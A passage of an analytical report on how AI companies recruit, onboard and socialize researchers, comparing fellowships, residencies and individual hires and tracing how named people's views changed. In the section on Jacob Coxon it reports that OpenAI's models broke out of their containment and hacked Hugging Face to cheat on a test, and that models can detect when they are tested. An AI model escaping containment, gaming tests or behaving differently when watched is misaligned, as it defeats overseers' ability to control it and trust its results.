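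In his letter, Bengio objects less to taking part in a program than to taking the job afterwards. A fellow who publishes a useful test and then moves to a university or a government institute has done what Bengio wants. His argument applies most directly to Anthropic's program, which looks for people interested in working there, and least to MATS, whose partners for summer 2026 included LawZero. If many safety researchers followed his advice, though, the developers would have to draw mentors from those who had decided to stay, and newcomers would hear fewer doubts from their mentors.

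## How individually negotiated hires enter the same companies

Nicholas Carlini, a mentor in Anthropic's security fellowship, joined the company in 2025 on very different terms from a fellow's. He explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he left Google DeepMind after seven years because its leadership had made it harder to publish research on security flaws in AI. Before committing to one year at Anthropic, he spent well over twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers, and received assurances about his research.

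Few recruits can bargain like this. Most experienced researchers and engineers go through a standard set of interviews, and how much they can negotiate afterwards depends on the company.

### From first contact to offer

Candidates can apply through a company's website, but it helps to know someone who works there. Google DeepMind employees may refer only people they have a real connection with, and must be able to vouch for their work and their "alignment to our mission and values". For people without a contact at OpenAI, Harvard FAS Career Services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) suggests writing directly to recruiters and hiring managers.

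According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, candidates first talk to a recruiter or the hiring manager, then take one or more skills tests, such as a joint programming session or a take-home project. The final round is four to six hours of interviews with four to six people. Exponent's *OpenAI Interview Process*, a guide from an interview-coaching firm, estimates that the process takes three to four weeks and adds that OpenAI usually decides a candidate's team and level (the seniority grade on which pay depends) only at the end. Google DeepMind's process takes four to ten weeks, and candidates sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

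All three companies also ask about attitudes. OpenAI recommends reading its Charter, a statement of its principles, and Google DeepMind asks candidates to think about how its mission "resonates with you personally". Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview, according to Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Someone on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

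Individual hiring, like the residency and fellowship programs, selects for agreement with the company's aims. It does so imperfectly, because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching and can presumably guess which answers about money Anthropic prefers.

### What is open to negotiation

The term "individually negotiated" only partly fits hires at Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company assigns each candidate a level and does not negotiate it, because negotiating would be unfair. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*, quotes him applying the same rule to employees with outside offers. By contrast, IGotAnOffer, another coaching firm, writes that pay at Google DeepMind is always negotiable, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells help with negotiating.

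Meta went furthest in 2025 with its reported $100 million offers to staff at rival developers, and at least seven OpenAI employees accepted. Its most prominent recruit that year, Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang, came through a business deal. Meta paid billions of dollars to Scale, which prepares training data, in an agreement that let Wang come and run Meta's AI work.

Google had made a similar deal, paying more than $2 billion to bring in Noam Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.AI. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Barret Zoph, from the first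 class of Google's residency, was meanwhile leaving OpenAI for the second time.

Researchers at this level also weigh how much computing power they would get, whether the company is likely to lead the field, and whether they trust its management. Amodei argued in 2025 that money could not buy the "alignment with the mission" that Meta was after, and that Meta would attract the wrong people. A year later, a source told Axios that Amodei questioned whether Anthropic's own newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Critics replied, according to The Next Web, that Anthropic pays the highest salaries in the industry. A company that refuses to negotiate pay can still attract people who come for the money if its standard offer is high enough.

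Other terms can matter more to a researcher than pay. Carlini wanted to publish security research openly by default, in papers written for scientists, without changes by a press office or lawyer. He believed Anthropic shared this view, but admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and didn't know whether others would get the same assurances. He did not publish the wording of those assurances, so outsiders can't tell how firm they are.

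The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the foundation Open Philanthropy and was known for his public writing on AI risk. He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes what he had agreed beforehand about his writing. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. He can publish freely on everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the company's communications staff informally updated.

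Few employees of any large company have that much freedom. But the exception covers Claude's constitution, which Carlsmith will soon know far more about than most outside critics do. He acknowledged that informal pressure could also restrict him, and wrote that he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write as he wanted.

### The first weeks

New employees have less time to settle in than residents do. In *How to onboard at a startup vs big tech*, an anonymous engineer about to join Anthropic was nervous about the company's plan for new staff. Under the plan, new staff would finish one to three code changes in their first week and be fully productive after 30 days. The engineer was used to spending the first couple of weeks at larger companies listening to presentations. OpenAI's residents, by comparison, worked closely with a mentor for their first 60 to 90 days.

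Caudill, a software engineer, joined Anthropic after most of a year off (Caudill, 2026). He signed his contract a little over a month after first contact with its recruiters. Two weeks into the job, he was building a new team to make tools for the company's mobile developers. He recognized many of the problems from other fast-growing companies. He had no predecessor to copy, so he probably relied more on habits from earlier jobs than a newcomer to the field could.

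Anthropic still gives new staff an "onboarding buddy", an experienced colleague who helps them settle in. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, its programming tool, said in The Peterman Post's *How Anthropic Builds And How Engineering Will Change Soon* that newcomers can now get most technical help from Claude. He said they need the buddy to learn how the team works together and how to win support for an idea, or just to have a friend. If this is typical, AI now does much of the technical teaching, while colleagues still do most of the socialization.

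Some recruits to Google DeepMind already know their manager. Yi Tay returned in late 2024 after a year and a half at Reka, a startup he had co-founded. In *Returning to Google DeepMind* (Tay, 2024), written in his first week back, he reported that he would again work for Quoc Le, his previous manager. Even senior recruits may change their research agenda after they join. Tay had been known for work on model design and on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. A year after his return, he had mostly moved to reinforcement learning and reasoning, according to *2025 introspections* (Tay, 2025). The whole field was moving in that direction, so Google may not have caused the change.

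Experienced people can also get beginner's tasks. The engineer dmeister (2026), who had been the third employee of an AI startup, joined a storage team elsewhere at Google and was first assigned to find "flaky" tests, which pass or fail unpredictably when nobody has changed the code. This was comfortable work for someone who had done it hundreds of times. It resembled a resident's starter project, except that no decision on permanent hiring followed.

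### Orientation for all new staff

Individual hires rarely start entirely alone. Mitchell (2015), a technical writer, attended a week-long orientation covering the job and Google's culture. Google's AI residents also attended company orientation, alternating it with deep learning classes. Google DeepMind hires separately from the rest of Google, so its recruits may not get the same orientation today.

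Meta puts particular effort into building relationships among new hires. An engineer who joined in 2024 after 17 years at Google wrote in BitWorking's *Meta* (2024) that much of the first week consisted of activities to connect members of the "new hire class". The recruits did these together even though they presumably had different jobs and pay.

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest a similar practice. *Employee Onboarding Manager, Engineering and Research* describes a role running orientation and longer-term learning for technical staff, including research scientists, in line with the company's "operating principles and values". Another advertisement, *Onboarding Operations Coordinator* on Teal, mentions talks by company leaders and weekly sessions for applied engineers called "Fine Tuning for Humans", a play on the extra training that adjusts a model's behaviour. The advertisements show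 what OpenAI planned, but not whether every researcher attended.

The clearest evidence of cohort onboarding at Anthropic concerns sales staff, who go through a curriculum in recurring cohorts, according to Anthropic's *Sales Enablement Lead, GTM Onboarding*. Researchers may have something comparable. They can also hear from Amodei, the chief executive, who gives regular talks that a large fraction of the company attends and answers employees' questions on Slack (Fortune, 2026). An employee may therefore hear much more of his reasoning than a fellow who works in another building.

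Individual hires thus enter partly as a group, and their entry differs from a cohort program in degree. People who spend a week together before starting unrelated jobs have little reason to compare experiences later. Google's engineering residents had the same pay and faced the same hiring decision, so they had much more in common when they protested.

### Bargaining power

Carlini was in a strong position because he could instead have founded a security non-profit, for which he had several potential funders, or looked for a university post. He preferred Anthropic partly because he could leave after two months without harming anyone else, whereas a non-profit would have needed him for years. He acknowledged that being able to dictate the terms of his employment was a privilege.

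Savings help as well. Caudill could afford to wait for a job he really wanted, and Carlsmith planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave. Employees can save more than program participants. A commenter on Carlsmith's post estimated that Anthropic offered mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year, more than eight times what a fellow receives for four months. High pay strengthens an employee's position only if spending doesn't rise with it, which is why Carlsmith also mentioned his lifestyle.

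Employees are usually in a stronger position than fellows, but visas can reverse this. Anthropic sponsors visas and green cards for eligible employees, according to its *Shape how AI meets the world*, but not for fellows. An employee on a sponsored visa may have to leave the country if the job ends. A fellow who is a citizen has less money and no job security, but can fall out with Anthropic without that risk.

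The most general advantage of individual hires is that they already have the permanent job, so they don't spend their first months being assessed by a manager who will decide whether to keep them. The company can still fire them, as OpenAI did with the three safety employees in autumn 2026, and they can leave. Burleigh reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Leaving is evidently a realistic option, though these rates don't separate people who quit from those who were fired.

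### Do individual hires stay more independent?

Someone who arrives with settled views, a reputation and a secure job should be harder to influence than a newcomer hoping for an offer. The cases of the two safety researchers give this idea some support. At Google, Carlini had pushed papers through regardless of the rules, and he left when that became too difficult. Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in a post that a fellow hoping for a job there would need unusual confidence to write. He gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people.

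But both men chose a company they largely agreed with. Carlini picked Anthropic because its staff seemed to share his views on safety and publishing, so he had little to resist when he arrived. He apparently stayed well beyond the year he had planned, since Willison noted a report in 2026 that Carlini was to meet US officials alongside two senior Anthropic employees. He may have stayed because the company kept its promises, or because he grew more comfortable with its outlook.

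Equity, meaning shares in the company, works against independence more directly. Fellows receive none, and OpenAI's residents were not offered any before 2026. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in August 2025. A year later it was aiming for a stock-market listing at $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). The value of each share rose proportionally less because the company issued new ones, but an employee who joined in 2025 could still have a fortune at stake in a decision to delay a model.

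A commenter on Carlsmith's post argued that anyone who helps judge a model's safety should refuse equity for this reason. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question under review. He wanted some of the money for donations and some for his own security and his family, and he was unsure what rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff gave up their shares, for example, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid jobs.

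Giving the money away does not remove the conflict, because a higher share price still means more money for charity. One Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that the company matches equity donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their shares, and those from newer employees one to one, on up to a quarter. With the match, a million dollars in shares donated by an early employee becomes four million for charity.

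Another Anthropic employee thought equity had very little effect on their own decisions, and that they were swayed more by their social circle, a stable high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. Other commenters pointed out that people are often unaware of what sways them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to trust their self-assessment. If the employee is right, though, a close team could influence an individual hire more than shares do. Palazzolo reports in *The Cult of Anthropic* that some researchers describe the company's devoted staff as "cult"-like. Van Maanen and Schein would also expect the team to matter most for someone who enters alone.

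Owning shares may sometimes help an employee who disagrees with the company. One commenter suggested that an employee who argues for a costly safety measure could be more persuasive to colleagues if the measure would cost that employee money too.

The claim that individual hires keep more independence seems right for the few who have good alternatives, mainly because they can insist on terms and leave if the company breaks them. It is doubtful for most others. An ordinary employee has a more secure job than a fellow, but also owns shares that could lose value, works every day with one company's staff and has more secrets to keep.

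### Programs and individual hires compared

The entries for individual hires describe the usual case, and "varies" marks dimensions on which the documented cases differ.

| | Google residency, 2018 | OpenAI Residency, 2026 | Anthropic Fellows, safety track, 2026 | OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Individual hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Individual | Collective | Collective | Individual, often with a shared orientation |
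| Formal or informal | Informal | Informal | Formal | Formal | Informal |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Unknown | Sequential | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | No set term |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Serial | Serial | Serial | Varies |
| Investiture or divestiture | Investiture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Varies |
| Employment status | Temporary employee | Temporary employee | Stipend, not an employee | Stipend, not an employee | Permanent employee |
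| Internal access | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Yes, depending on the role |
| Who chooses the project | Resident, with mentors' agreement | Mostly the team | Fellow, from mentors' ideas | Unknown | Varies, from the manager to the recruit |

The hires differ in whether their entry was serial, meaning that an experienced colleague guided them into the job. Shihipar's new colleagues at Anthropic have a buddy, while Caudill was starting a team. The founder of Super.com, who blogs as henrythe9th, took a special projects role across several Anthropic departments that he called "unique", so it had no previous holder. Carlini and Carlsmith clearly experienced investiture, in which an employer accepts newcomers as they are, because they secured the right to keep working or writing largely as before. Nothing comparable is known about the others.

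The fixed–variable dimension fits individual hires poorly. For a resident, it concerns when the company will decide whether to offer a permanent job, a decision it has already made for an individual hire. The dimension could still apply to promotions, but the companies' hiring guides give no timetable for them.

### Where the line blurs

OpenAI's Residency is the hardest program to distinguish from individual hiring. Under rolling entry, a resident joins a particular team directly, earns a salary and, from 2026, may receive shares. A regular recruit also learns which team they will join before starting. Offering everyone the same terms no longer clearly distinguishes a program from individual hiring, because Anthropic won't negotiate levels even with permanent staff.

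The Residency is still a separate route because it lasts a fixed six months and does not guarantee a job afterwards. Residents are also new to AI research, whereas most individual hires in research are not. Comparing the two groups within one team would keep the colleagues and the manager roughly constant. But if the groups differed in how freely they disagreed, the cause could be the residents' job insecurity or their inexperience. Separating the two would require also including permanent recruits who were new to the field. Anthropic probably has many of them, since about half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning.

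Carlini's planned year at Anthropic resembled a residency in that it had a set length and a decision at the end, but Carlini himself would make that decision.

Other people combine two routes, so they don't fit a simple comparison between program graduates and outsiders. Xue (2024) joined Google DeepMind as a senior research scientist after a PhD and reported to a mentor from an earlier internship there. He was formally a new hire, but his socialization had begun during the internship. Ziyue Wang reached a safety job at Google DeepMind with the help of a "20% project", which lets Google employees spend part of their time on work outside their main job.

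Employees who arrive through an acquisition enter as a group without having joined a program. OpenAI has recruiting staff who handle acquisitions, from the first checks on a company to the arrival of its employees, according to OpenAI's *Program Manager, M&A Recruiting*. Because acquired employees already share habits and loyalties from their old company, they may arrive with the solidarity that Epstein thought some groups of newcomers might develop.

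## What participants say about how their views changed

Six people who went through programs at Google or OpenAI have said publicly what changed for them there, or have described their earlier interests in enough detail to suggest that little changed. Six others, most of whom seem to have been hired individually, have explained their views when joining or leaving a company, or after returning to one. These twelve people are examples, not a representative sample. For instance, none of the six program participants was a safety fellow, although Anthropic and MATS have each supported hundreds of researchers, some of whom have surely written about the experience.

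A resident may learn to write good code without changing their views about AI or their employer. The timing of a change also matters, because someone who changes plans during a one-year residency has had fewer other influences than an employee who becomes alarmed after three years in the industry.

### Two changed plans at Google

Melody Guan is one of the few participants who named her old plan, her new plan and the cause of the change. She joined the first class of Google's residency in 2016 intending to do a PhD in statistics. In a July 2017 statement at the top of Metz and Liu's post on Google's research blog, she said her experience had "spurred" her to enter Stanford's computer science program instead. US graduate programs usually take applications around December for the following autumn, so she had probably decided about halfway through the residency.

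She also learned serious programming there, which she may have needed before a computer science degree made sense to her. But Guan didn't say whether she had come to expect more from AI or to worry about it more. Statisticians also work on machine learning, so she could have changed departments without changing her opinion of the technology.

Raffel, from the same class, changed his mind about where to work when he chose Google over a university post. His field was machine learning before, during and after the residency. Since one member of the class went back to a university and another gave up a plan to do so, it is hard to say that the residency pushed people in any one direction.

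### What Andrin meant by "scrappiness"

At OpenAI's information session in August 2024, Hehir asked Andrin how he had changed most since his first days as a resident. In the recording OpenAI published, Andrin answered "scrappiness". He explained that OpenAI's researchers change their shared code so often that it regularly breaks, and that a newcomer can lose days or weeks to a problem someone else caused. He had learned to find whoever made the change and ask them to explain it, or to swap the problem for one he could solve. None of this had been obvious to him when he joined.

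Scrappiness in this sense is mostly a working habit, but it includes a belief about research. Andrin had become comfortable starting on a problem before he understood it, collecting some data and then deciding where to go next. He also said he had not at first appreciated how flexible a researcher needs to be about direction. The problems his colleagues cared about had changed quite a bit since he arrived.

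He credited the company's culture. He saw colleagues getting things done quickly, tried it himself and found it satisfying. When one of his ideas beat the existing methods, he found the feeling "addictive". This is close to a textbook description of socialization, in which a newcomer copies the people around him and enjoys the results. In Van Maanen and Schein's terms, he sounds custodial about methods, since he adopted the way of working he found there.

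Andrin said less about whether his aims had changed. He told the audience that people at OpenAI really believe in the mission and want AI to benefit everyone, and that he hadn't seen such drive or collaboration in his earlier jobs at hedge funds. He didn't say that he had once cared less about the mission or disagreed with it.

Hehir told a similar story second-hand. A former resident, whom she did not name, had told her that becoming a permanent employee felt no different, except that they were now much faster. At the start, they had already felt that they were working harder and faster than ever before. They attributed the improvement to the quality of their colleagues. The anecdote describes a gain in skill rather than a change of opinion.

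### What Andrin would have done otherwise

Hehir also asked Andrin what he would be doing if he had never joined. He said that with only what he knew before, he would probably have carried on as a hedge-fund researcher or gone into academic mathematics, because he enjoyed that work and was good at it. Knowing what he knew in 2024, he would want to work on AI even if OpenAI were not an option, because "AI is the future". He said too few people were working on areas such as education, health care and policy research, including how to distribute AI safely and fairly.

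Andrin's career plans clearly changed. It is less clear whether his expectations of AI did, because he never said what he had thought of the technology's prospects before he joined. He might have doubted them, or thought AI very promising but seen no way into the field. He did apply to a program for people who wanted to move into it.

Andrin had been at OpenAI for about 15 months when he spoke, only six of them as a resident. He did not say when in that time he became convinced. He may have been convinced in his first weeks, during his permanent job, or by the general progress of AI in 2023 and 2024, which was also visible outside the company.

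### Interests that came before the program

Christina Kim was already fascinated by artificial general intelligence (AGI) when she applied to the Scholars program. In the talk that OpenAI posted in May 2024, she recalled working on machine learning at a startup called Sourceress while living with several OpenAI researchers. They had just published GPT-2, an early language model, and suggested that she base a startup on such models. She was more interested in AGI, which she thought might be the coolest technology anyone could contribute to in their lifetime. She began teaching herself before joining the Scholars program.

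OpenAI's researchers may well have influenced Kim, but as her roommates, before the program began. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and her class of Scholars started in October 2020, so she had probably held this interest for a year or more by then. A questionnaire on the first day of the program would have shown that she was already enthusiastic. Epstein defines socialization as starting at the first contact with an organisation, so those conversations at home might even count as the beginning of it.

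Brydon Eastman, who spoke at the same event, described tastes that had stayed the same through two changes of field. As a student he chose mathematical biology, which uses equations to describe things like the spread of a cancer, because the subject was young and physics seemed finished to him by comparison. He liked his work at OpenAI on post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves, for the same reason. It was a young discipline inside another young discipline, and researchers were finding new ways of doing things every couple of months.

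Eastman's interest in OpenAI also predated his residency. As a graduate student he read a blog post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about recurrent neural networks, an earlier design for models that handle text. He trained one, used it to write a song with friends and started following the company. When he became a resident after a PhD and a job at a financial technology firm, the move felt natural and the research process familiar. He had to go back over the software engineering he had learned as an undergraduate, which he now considered essential, but he did not describe this as a change of mind.

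In advice to the audience, Kim warned software engineers that research is even harder to schedule than engineering, and that they would have to learn when to give up on an idea. Eastman thought that residents who failed had tried to perfect their ideas too early. Kim and Eastman may have learned these lessons in their programs, but neither said they had once believed otherwise, so their remarks aren't evidence that their views changed.

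### One intern, three changes

A member of OpenAI's first intern cohort described three changes in the article for The Next Web and gave each a different cause. Before the internship, the intern had thought mainly about becoming a stronger programmer. Afterwards, the goal was to become a better judge of systems, able to distinguish software that only looks correct from software people can rely on. The intern explicitly credited the time at OpenAI with this change. Such a change in professional judgement makes sense for someone working where AI could produce plausible code very quickly.

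The intern had also once doubted that AI coding tools were much use for serious engineering, but changed their mind when the tools became good enough to write code and tests and to help with unfamiliar systems. The intern places the doubt "earlier in my career" and does not connect the change to OpenAI. A programmer at any company could have changed their mind the same way in those years by trying the newer tools.

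The third change came with the move to San Francisco, where being around people who were building ambitious things made the pace of the industry "feel real" to the intern. This seems to be a change in how vividly the intern felt that pace, and the article contains no forecast of AI progress from before or after the move. The intern would have met such people at OpenAI too, but the article attributes the change to the city.

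The intern also argues that AI agents are riskier than chatbots because an agent can take a wrong action, not just give a wrong answer. Engineers therefore have to think about testing, oversight and when a person should step in. The article doesn't include the intern's earlier opinion, so it is unclear whether this view came from the internship, though it plausibly did.

| Person and program | When and where | Employer then | Before | After | What changed |
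|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan, Google residency | July 2017, Google's research blog | Google, about to leave for Stanford | Planned a statistics PhD | Chose computer science | Career plans |
| Raffel, Google residency | 2017, own website | Google | Planned a university post | Stayed at Google | Career plans |
| Kim, OpenAI Scholars | May 2024, OpenAI talk | OpenAI | Already drawn to general AI | Still finds the field exciting | No change reported |
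| Eastman, OpenAI Residency | May 2024, OpenAI talk | OpenAI | Liked young fields | Likes AI for the same reason | No change reported |
| Andrin, OpenAI Residency | August 2024, OpenAI information session | OpenAI | Would have stayed in finance or mathematics; did not see the value of scrappiness | Would work on AI anywhere; prizes scrappiness and flexibility | Career plans, working habits, research judgement |
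| Intern, OpenAI's first cohort | After the internship, The Next Web | Not named | Wanted to be a stronger programmer; doubted coding tools | Wants to judge systems well; uses the tools regularly | Professional judgement; opinion of coding tools |

None of the six describes changing their estimate of the danger from AI, coming to think less of the company, or wanting a permanent job and failing to get one. Eastman's classmates who left without an offer could fill part of that gap, since they went through the same program at the same time and might remember it differently.

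### Concerns that came first

Several of the individual hires had firm views about AI before they started. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith recalled joining the foundation full-time in early 2019 and working on a new team that examined the main beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially beliefs about very powerful AI. An early summary of these beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Nearly seven years later, he thought this had been the right focus.

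Carlsmith published the post on 3 November 2025, a few days after leaving the foundation and about two weeks before his first day at Anthropic. It therefore can't show any effect of working there, although he had shared it with the communications staff of both organisations. It records in detail the opinions he arrived with, including his double-digit estimate of the chance of catastrophe and his judgement that no company had an adequate plan. Readers could compare these opinions with anything he writes about the same questions in a few years.

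The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman left a shorter record of the same kind. Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reported in July 2026 that the Fields Medal winner was about to join OpenAI. Tsimerman considered AI safety the most important issue of our time and thought the best place to work on it was inside a company that builds the models. Bengio had a similar concern but reached the opposite conclusion. Since Tsimerman was already worried about AI before joining, his saying so later would reveal little about OpenAI's influence on him. If he changed his mind about the best place to work on safety, that might reveal more.

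Mrinank Sharma was interested in safety before he joined Anthropic, by his own account. NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* quotes the letter he wrote to colleagues when he resigned in February 2026, in which he said he had arrived in San Francisco two years earlier, after finishing his PhD, wanting to contribute to AI safety. He listed his work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He wrote that he had "achieved what I wanted here", which describes a finished task, and his resignation alone is not a reason to read disillusionment into it.

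### Losing and regaining belief in general AI

Alexey Guzey, a blogger who has worked at OpenAI twice, changed his mind about AI in both directions. In Guzey (2025), *Why I believe in AGI (again)*, he recalls that he once had an "apocalyptic-style" belief that AI would radically change or destroy the world within three to five years. OpenAI fired him in late 2023. He now thinks that the belief and his inability to do anything about it overwhelmed him. For most of 2024 he hardly used ChatGPT, and the only AI news he followed was about how general AI was not happening.

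Around October 2024 he began to suspect that he was avoiding the subject for emotional reasons. He took another job at OpenAI, partly to make sure he had got over the first one, and started in January 2025. He had also started dating someone from outside the industry who used ChatGPT for about 12 hours a day. Watching her, he could no longer believe that AI was not happening. He says the job and the relationship together let him notice evidence he had been ignoring.

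In September 2024 he saw a post mocking OpenAI's o1 model for missing the obvious answer to a logic puzzle. He laughed along and kept it as proof that such models were stupid. In April 2025 he tried the puzzle on a newer model, o3, which made the same mistake but solved the puzzle when he asked it to read the question more carefully. He concluded that the model understood the problem and had not paid attention.

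It's impossible to say how much of this came from working at OpenAI. The models had improved too, and by then ChatGPT could do most of the tasks on his 2024 list of failures. He also had arguments that did not depend on where he worked, such as reinforcement learning's success at finding creative solutions in chess and Go. His account is still unusual among the twelve because he names his employer as one cause of a changed belief about AI itself and seems to have taken the job while still a doubter.

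Guzey regained his belief in a somewhat different form, and he no longer expects the world to end in three to five years. He now thinks the idea of "general intelligence" is not very meaningful. He considers debates about when AGI will arrive largely obsolete because AI products already earn enough to pay for more research. He also thinks AI can keep improving only as long as people find it useful.

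### Leaving with the same goal

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help write safety policies for outside developers' use of the company's models, and later worked with Miles Brundage on policy research. She left in late 2024. In a farewell message to colleagues, which she then published, she wrote that her motivation had always been the goal of safe and beneficial general AI. After Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, she thought she could pursue that goal better from outside.

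Campbell's goal stayed the same, but her opinion of OpenAI changed. Some events of the previous year had unsettled her, as had the departure of so many people who had shaped the culture. She still praised the company for supporting unusual research, such as work on whether AI systems could be conscious. She urged those who remained to consider that the current approach to safety might not be enough for far more powerful systems. She did not say she had once thought it would be enough, so her message is not evidence that her estimate of the risk had risen.

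Campbell's opinion of OpenAI also changed years after she joined, and she linked the change to particular events, whereas Guan changed plans within a single year of training. A newcomer in 2021 could not have formed Campbell's later opinion, because the company had not yet done the things that troubled her.

### How Coxon entered

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a post on X that tens of millions of people saw within a day. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". The available facts about his career suggest that he is not an example of how these companies' entry programs affect people.

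Jacob Coxon took a job at OpenAI in 2023, worked on projects including GPT-4o, and moved to Anthropic in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, which cites Business Insider. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before his shares would have vested, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He almost certainly joined Anthropic as an individual hire, because its fellows receive no shares and a researcher with three years at OpenAI would have had little reason to apply for a fellowship.

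How Coxon joined OpenAI is less certain. Ordinary hiring seems more likely than the residency OpenAI was running in 2023, since the residency took only a few dozen people a year and Gizmodo mentions a job but not a program. He would still have been a plausible candidate for the residency, because he was about 24, had studied mathematics at Cambridge and was moving into AI from outside. Even if he was a resident, he resigned from a different company about three years later.

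### What changed for Coxon

Coxon explained his resignation in a TIME interview by Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which The Bhutanese reprinted. He had concluded that AI development was speeding up and was not under control, though no single discovery had made him leave. As evidence of the speed-up, he pointed to mathematics, where AI companies had recently announced solutions to several old problems. The most notable was the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow, which OpenAI said it had resolved with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. He feared that if the same thing happened in AI research, each generation of models would speed up the development of the next.

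The attack on Hugging Face strongly influenced the second conclusion. OpenAI's models had broken out of the system meant to contain them and hacked the company to cheat on a test. AI escaping human control now seemed plausible to Coxon, and perhaps urgent. He called it the "default trajectory" for the next couple of years unless people acted. He told Mills that models can often detect when somebody is testing them, and that he now dealt daily at work with what had once been science fiction.

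These changes in what he expected from AI followed events that he could date. His estimate of the risk is harder to trace, because he gave no figure for 2023. When Booth asked if he regretted helping to build the technology, he answered "Definitely", but added that the world had looked very different three years earlier. He also said that it takes time to absorb emotionally that there is a decent chance of everything going wrong, so he may have accepted the danger as an argument long before he felt it.

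His opinion of the two companies is also more complicated than the post on X suggests. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that any company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models. The two statements are compatible if Coxon considers taking part in the race irresponsible in itself. He also found that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, which he blamed partly on a habit of leaks. In his view, more of OpenAI's staff were there only for the money or had not thought about the stakes.

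Some of his former colleagues agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment methods, publicly confirmed that people there believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best. An employee's decision to stay is therefore poor evidence that they have stopped worrying.

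| Person | When and where | Employer then | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Late 2024, published farewell message | Leaving OpenAI | Pursued safe AI inside the company | Thinks she can do so better outside | Opinion of the company, career plans |
| Guzey | 2025, own website | OpenAI, since January 2025 | Feared general AI, then stopped believing in it | Believes in it again, more calmly | Expectations of AI progress |
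| Carlsmith | November 2025, own newsletter | Between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic | Long concerned about AI risk | Same concern, new role | Career plans |
| Sharma | February 2026, letter to colleagues | Leaving Anthropic | Wanted to contribute to AI safety | Felt he had done what he wanted | No change of belief in the quoted passage |
| Tsimerman | July 2026, BetaKit | About to join OpenAI | Saw AI safety as the most important issue | Not yet known | None yet; he had not started |
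| Coxon | September 2026, X and press interviews | Had just left Anthropic | Saw a "very different" world in 2023 | Sees AI speeding up and out of control | Expectations of AI progress, opinion of both companies |

The program participants mostly describe changes in their plans and in how they work, while Guzey, Campbell and Coxon describe changes in what they think of AI or of a company. Time in the industry may explain part of this difference, since Campbell and Coxon had each spent about three years in it. The occasion on which each person spoke probably explains more. Andrin was speaking to people who wanted to apply, and nobody asked him whether AI might kill everyone. Coxon may well have become scrappier at OpenAI too, but journalists had no reason to ask about that.

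## Whether the programs change views or select for them

Suppose most former fellows now employed at Anthropic share its view that careful companies should help build powerful AI. The fellowship may have persuaded them, or people who disagreed may never have applied or may have left along the way. Either explanation would account for the agreement among those who now work there.

### How newcomers come to agree with their employer

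Applicants are already an unusual group, since someone who agrees with Bengio's open letter is unlikely to sit through the roughly eight hours of tests and interviews that Anthropic required in summer 2025. The companies then narrow the group further. Anthropic prefers fellows who would be interested in a permanent job, and OpenAI's interviewers ask prospective residents about its mission. Such screening can favour people who agree with the company even if nobody sets out to reject critics, because applicants who admire a company's research have often read more of it and can discuss it better.

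A program can change a fellow's views in several ways. The fellow may pick up opinions from a mentor, or hide doubts to get a job and gradually stop having them. The fellow may also run an experiment, find that a model behaves worse than expected, and become more worried. Few people would object to this last kind of change, because it is ordinary learning from evidence.

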